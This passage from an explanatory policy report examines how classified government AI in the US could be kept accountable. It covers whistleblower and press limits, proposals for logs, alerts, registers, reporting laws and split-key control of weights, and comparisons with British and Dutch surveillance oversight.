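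Protection against retaliation is also incomplete. The law bars agencies from punishing intelligence employees for lawful reports, and since 2018 it has also covered the agencies' contractors. But the remedies are mostly internal, and courts rarely review the loss of a security clearance, which can end a career in this field. An employee at a cloud company who makes a report may simply be moved to another project.

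Concerns about classified AI are also harder to report because a mere disagreement about policy doesn't count as an "urgent concern." An engineer who notices a model ranking Americans may not know whether a secret legal opinion allows it. If one does, the complaint may look like a disagreement with the agency's lawyers.

Automation also leaves fewer people who could use these routes. Three engineers running a model might do the profiling of protesters that would otherwise take 50 analysts a year.

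### The press inside and outside the Pentagon

American law protects journalists better when they publish secrets than when they try to obtain them. Since 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, the government has had great difficulty blocking publication. But reporters have no general right to enter government buildings or to keep their sources secret in federal court.

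The Trump administration has put pressure on reporters and their sources. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ended a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her devices while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. A search like this can frighten sources who have nothing to do with the case.

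Under a Pentagon policy introduced in autumn 2025, reporters could lose their credentials for seeking information the department had not authorized for release. Most major news organizations gave up their passes rather than accept the policy, and The New York Times sued in December. By the summer of 2026, the case had turned to a rule requiring journalists to have a government escort in the building. A judge found that the rule probably violated press freedom (AP, *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight*, 2026). On July 16, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to restore it for the time being (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). The court also agreed to speed up the full appeal (Singh, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*, 2026).

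The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in keeping visitors away from secret work. But an official who doubts the safety of a new AI system is unlikely to tell a reporter in front of an escort, even if the doubts involve nothing classified.

The restrictions have not stopped reporting on classified AI. Journalists revealed the spy agencies' chip shortage and the NSA's continued use of Anthropic's model. On April 9, they also revealed the surveillance court's March objections, within about three weeks of the ruling. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public learned from the press that the surveillance could continue into 2027. All these stories relied on people willing to talk to reporters, which the administration has made riskier.

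### What could be public without doing harm

Secrecy protects the government's informants, its technical methods, and foreign partners who may stop helping if their role becomes public. Adversaries adapt when they learn how they are being watched. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed many of the codes that American analysts had been reading, probably because a Soviet agent among the code breakers had warned Moscow. The United States then knew much less about Soviet military plans when the Korean War began in 1950.

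An AI system could lose its value in the same way. If smugglers learned that a model flagged phones that were switched on only near a border, they would leave their phones on. If a hostile government learned that a model translated one dialect badly, its agents could use that dialect.

The government's reporting on Section 702 surveillance shows that agencies can disclose much more than they do about most classified AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines* (2026) reports that 63 percent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a 98.9 percent compliance rate for the FBI searches about Americans that the Justice Department reviewed. The government chose these figures while asking Congress to renew the law, so they are a poor measure of the program's overall value. But publishing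 them suggests that it saw little danger in releasing such totals.

| Fact about classified AI | How much it would help an adversary | Could it be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules for using AI on Americans' data | Very little, if examples involving real targets are removed | Yes |
| Yearly number of Americans flagged, and how many flags proved wrong | Very little, as a national total | Yes |
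| Number of times a system broke the rules | Little, without technical details | Yes |
| Main suppliers of models | Some, because it tells hackers where to look | Usually. The Pentagon has already named eight companies |
| Amount of computing used for classified AI | Some, because it suggests how much an agency can analyze | In rough totals, not by mission |
| Error rates for one language or country | A lot, because they show where to hide | No |
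| Targets, and the signs a model looks for | A lot | No |

The best objection to publishing even harmless-looking facts is that an adversary can combine them. A supplier's name, a building's power supply and a job advertisement might together reveal what a site does, and AI makes such combinations easier to find. This is a good reason to release annual national totals instead of details of each system, but a weak reason to hide the legal rules, which reveal little about who is under surveillance or how well the surveillance works.

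The engineer could not learn from any of these disclosures whether the model had flagged him. The government has a good reason not to answer him directly, because someone who really was planning an attack could ask the same question.

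## Proposals for keeping classified AI answerable

The government can refuse to tell the engineer whether a model flagged him and still let someone else check the flag. That person would need a clearance, access to the system and a job that the president can't take away. Most proposals for overseeing classified AI would create positions like this or help existing overseers do this work.

Limiting the number of chips an agency has would not be enough to prevent abuse. At six chips per copy, an agency could run 100 copies of a lab's model for testing on 600 chips, so checking the labs doesn't require an enormous data center. But the agency could also use those 600 chips to profile 50,000 protesters in about a week. The profiling might cost $200,000, which buys 100,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour per chip, or about seven days on 600 chips. Because a government with enough compute to check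 the labs also has enough to abuse, the safeguards have to cover what it does with the chips.

### Treating risky AI like covert action

No general law requires a named official to approve dangerous uses of classified AI or report them to Congress. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a law that would require both. The law would cover AI that poses a significant risk of killing people, or that could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations if its existence leaked. Her examples include systems that could start an armed conflict by themselves or lead directly to decisions to detain people.

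Before an agency used such a system, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination". It would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use is necessary and legal and that its benefits outweigh the risks. The president would have to promptly notify certain committees and keep them informed of significant failures and changes.

Several administrations responded to the covert-action law by having lawyers from different agencies review draft findings together. Deeks expects an AI law to have the same effect, which would make it harder for a president to rely on one friendly lawyer, as Bush did with John Yoo. If presidential approval took too long, she would accept signatures from Cabinet members instead, though a president could then deny having known.

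This law would probably not cover the list of protesters, because the list kills nobody and an agent would still have to decide whether to arrest anyone on it. Congress could close this gap by extending the law to AI that ranks or identifies Americans.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, argues that rules for covert action and war assume separate events that a president can report one at a time, but an AI system that helps run a battlefield may run continuously. Congress would have to choose which decisions or incidents require notice. A sensible rule might require notice whenever an agency gives a system a new purpose, a new source of data or more freedom to act.

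### Reports, and a committee to read them

If Congress can't agree on such a law, Deeks writes in Just Security that it should at least require reports on national security AI. Presidents already have to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, for example. Reports on AI would help with the most basic failure, which is that committees may not know a system exists.

Patel's best evidence that more openness is possible comes from the surveillance court. Congress required the government to review the court's important rulings for release, and the published versions have helped outsiders judge whether programs were legal. She suggested a similar review for the lists of high-impact AI that agencies had to keep under NSM-25. Congress would now have to require those lists by law. She also wants the agencies' internal watchdogs to have minimum staffing and to answer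 directly to the committees.

Agencies could satisfy a vague reporting duty with vague reports. Patel worries about boilerplate and doubts that lawmakers and their staff have the expertise to evaluate technical material. A law that required specific figures, such as how many Americans a system flagged and how many of those flags proved wrong, would be harder to evade.

A bipartisan Senate bill from October shows how specific such a law can be. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours and serious flaws or worrying behavior within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Because the reports would go to the Pentagon, the bill would strengthen the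 government's check on the labs, but it would give Congress a better check on the government only if lawmakers also required the Pentagon to pass the reports on.

Deeks's other idea for Congress is a joint committee on AI, with permanent staff and a subcommittee for national security. Separate committees now oversee the spy agency that builds a list of targets and the military unit that acts on it. A joint committee could follow an AI system through both. The old atomic energy committee shows that lawmakers can master a secret technology but can also become its champions. Patel adds in a review that a Congress in which both parties see AI as the key to competing with China may not want to scrutinize the technology closely. Term limits for committee members might help.

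### Companies, allies and states

Deeks also hopes that companies, allies and states can restrain the executive, though she said in a March 2026 lecture that "none of them is perfect" (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

Patel doubted that technology companies would restrain the government, since they were lobbying for more military AI and less regulation. She was mostly proved right in 2026, when eight companies agreed to terms like those Anthropic had refused. Still, Anthropic's refusal made a private contract dispute public and got Congress interested in military AI.

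Allies can withhold intelligence. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. The strikes continued, so refusing to share intelligence may keep an ally out of an operation without ending it.

States hold records that would be useful for profiling people. When the Justice Department demanded complete voter rolls in 2025, many states refused and it had to sue them, which at least put the dispute before judges. But an agency can often buy similar information from data brokers.

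### Logs, alerts and auditors

As AI takes over officials' work, fewer people remain who might refuse an unlawful order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* includes several record-keeping measures to compensate for this. Agencies would log all their use of AI, and the law would class the logs as federal records, so officials could no longer discard an exchange because they considered it unimportant.

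Storing the logs would cost very little. If an agency ran a million AI tasks a day and each left 100 kilobytes of text, a year's logs would fit on two large hard drives. Keeping the logs safe from the agency is harder. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and prosecutors later decided not to charge anyone. Someone outside the agency should therefore receive a copy of each log as soon as the system creates it.

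Forethought also proposes software that would automatically report suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, such as a committee or the surveillance court. Suppose 10 of the million daily tasks are abusive, and the software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Overseers would get nine real alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take about 32 full-time reviewers, close to the whole staff of an intelligence committee.

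Reading a random tenth of the alerts would take only three reviewers. Each abusive task would have a 9 percent chance of reaching a reviewer, so in a week with 70 such tasks, the chance of reviewers seeing at least one would be 99.9 percent. Sampling is good at finding an abusive program that runs for weeks, but it would usually miss a single abusive search. The calculation assumes that the software doesn't miss the same kind of abuse every time, but an agency that wrote the software's rules could make it ignore certain kinds of abuse.

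Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than people because it thinks "out loud" and creates records automatically. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that the advantage of visible reasoning is shrinking, but logs can still record what the model read, answered and did.

The labs may supply some of the tools for reading these logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also promises trials of software for examining AI-assisted decisions. The spy agencies' chip request is about 1,800 times as large as the $5 million. The company says overseers will keep control of their evidence and findings, but an inspector investigating an OpenAI model should not have to rely only on OpenAI's software.

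Forethought proposes giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO) more capacity to audit national security AI. More auditors would help GAO at the Pentagon, but at the spy agencies it would also need stronger legal rights.

### A register that can't be secret

Nobody can ask for the logs of a system they don't know exists. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of important AI decisions that would include military and intelligence programs. A government could classify an entry's contents but not its existence.

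Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would get a summary. Every AI agent working on standing instructions would also need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Legislatures could enforce these requirements by refusing to fund programs that didn't comply.

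Britain already publishes something similar for surveillance. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers, reported 27 warrants for intercepting communications in bulk, but did not say what they were for. It also would not say whether ministers had issued any national security notices, which are secret orders to telecom companies. Governments sometimes consider even the existence of a decision too sensitive to reveal. For example, a sudden rise in one small agency's entries could reveal that it was planning something. Publishing combined totals a few months late would reduce that risk.

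An agency might also rewrite the register after a scandal. To guard against this, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the register every week, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. An inspector could later use the fingerprint to detect tampering, but not to find a decision that nobody had entered.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the register would achieve little if officials added objections only after the decision, or if a bad record had no consequences. No government has tried such a register for classified AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in the idea.

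### One search, from request to refusal

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that an American charity worker is helping a foreign group plan an attack on a power station. The agent asks an AI assistant on a classified network to find the charity worker's messages in the Section 702 data and summarize them.

The FBI approves such searches itself, under procedures that Congress wrote into law in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to require a court order instead. The table combines their request with the proposals for logs and alerts.

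| Step | Current rules | With the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An FBI supervisor or lawyer | A surveillance court judge, with an exception for emergencies |
| What the FBI logs | The search term, the agent's reason and the approval | Also the agent's exact instructions, the model's version, the messages it read and its answer |
| Who outside the executive sees the log | Usually nobody at the time. The court and Congress later get totals and reports of violations | The court gets a copy at once, and cleared committee staff and GAO auditors can inspect it |
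| If the executive blocks access | Overseers may not notice | The missing data sets off an alert, and the court can stop approving searches |

The most useful check would be a simple comparison between the searches in the log and the searches the court had approved. Software could do this and send an alert about any search without a matching approval, and nobody would have to understand how the model worked.

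If the attorney general ordered the FBI to stop sending the logs, the court would know within a day. It could refuse to approve more searches and, at its next yearly review, refuse to renew the program. Congress could also have used an earlier spending bill to forbid the FBI to spend money on searches without live logs. That ban would apply without a new vote or the president's signature.

None of this would physically stop an agent whose agency runs the machines. But overseers would know that the FBI was hiding something, whereas today they can't tell a hidden search from no search.

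The number of cases seems manageable. In 2025 the FBI averaged about 20 searches a day for Americans' information. In 2024 British judges considered about 6,100 warrants for intercepting particular people's communications or hacking their devices. But AI could increase the number of searches. An agent could also avoid naming anyone by telling the model to read everything and flag possible attackers. The law would have to treat that instruction as a search too, with its own approval, owner and expiry date.

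### What British and Dutch reviewers can do

In Britain, warrants for the most intrusive surveillance need approval from a minister and then from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 of more than 7,000 applications. So few refusals may mean that they defer to ministers, or that agencies seldom send them weak applications. They also asked for more information in 93 cases, and agencies revised some of those applications to get approval, so the number of refusals understates the commissioners' influence.

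IPCO can compel agencies to hand over documents, and it has had to use this power. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show IPCO some assessments behind requests for secret operations. The foreign secretary backed the refusal on July 3, 2024, the day before an election brought in a new government. IPCO sent his successor a formal demand and got the documents that September, ten months after the inspection.

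A panel of outside technologists advises IPCO and joins some inspections, including at MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's domestic security and signals intelligence agencies. In 2024 the panel helped IPCO define which AI it should examine. The definition covers AI that agencies use to seek surveillance warrants, carry out surveillance or analyze the results, but it wouldn't cover most battlefield AI. IPCO relies on agencies to report most of their own errors. The government cut IPCO's budget by about 4 percent for 2025–26, to £15.3 million, while its workload was growing.

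The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. TIB, a three-member committee, reviews requests to use intrusive powers after a minister has approved them, and it can block an operation before it starts. It can demand more information or a presentation before deciding. TIB received 4,445 requests in 2024, and the number it assessed rose again in 2025. The other body, CTIVD, checks whether the services follow the rules during and after an operation.

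The Dutch services complained that this system was too slow for hunting foreign hackers. Parliament passed a temporary law that moved some of the checking from TIB to CTIVD and let CTIVD stop operations already under way. TIB's technical expert, Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan weakened review. The services then had to wait to use the new law because CTIVD lacked space and staff, according to a letter to parliament from TIB (2025). CTIVD has since hired many new people and moved to a temporary office, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*.

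The EU's AI Act leaves the gaps in Dutch oversight open because it exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies it. If a police force also uses the system for ordinary crime, the act can apply to that use. Within the EU, checks on spy agencies' AI therefore depend mostly on each country's laws.

### Dividing control of a government project

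If the government built frontier models itself, checking individual searches would not be enough, because whoever ran the project might control the strongest AI in the country. Forethought wants someone to design a project with divided power before a crisis, since officials in a crisis are likely to adopt whatever plan already exists. Its suggestions include a board representing several interests, compulsory outside audits and an end date. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also proposes board-approved limits on what AI systems may do on their own authority, and a plan for responding to a power grab from inside the project.

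Encryption could help enforce these rules. The project could encrypt the model's weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them. A director who held one part would need two accomplices to use the weights secretly, and three holders who objected could keep the model locked. But once the weights are unlocked and running, someone who controls the machines may be able to copy them.

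Choosing the five people would be difficult too. If they all worked for the executive, the president could replace them. Giving a part to the head of GAO might be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. Reading logs is therefore legally safer for Congress and GAO than approving operations.

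Nuclear weapons show the limits of such arrangements. The American military requires at least two people to carry out a launch, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone still decides whether to launch.

### Would these checks help America's rivals?

Supporters of faster adoption argue that China's government has no independent courts or opposition to satisfy, so every American safeguard gives it an advantage. This is a serious objection. Deeks herself says the United States will need AI to answer cyberattacks faster than people can. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow adoption and prefers rules that add protection without reducing capability much.

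Some of the proposals would take much longer than others. Logging happens while the system works, so it causes almost no delay. A presidential signature or a court order takes longer, which is a good reason to require them only for the most dangerous systems and for searches about Americans. For automated cyber defense, officials could approve a set of permitted responses in advance and review the logs afterwards. Outside approval can also be fast. IPCO aims to process urgent police requests for phone and internet records within six working hours.

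Oversight is also not the main cause of delay now. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, wants faster adoption and points to poor procurement and a lack of classified computing. The Brennan Center argues that oversight throughout a military AI program can decide whether it succeeds. That is plausible, because a targeting system that fails in use causes more delay than a test that would have caught the fault. But the argument doesn't apply to every safeguard. Requiring a court order to search Americans' messages would protect their privacy without making the model more accurate, so Congress would have to decide that the privacy is worth the delay.
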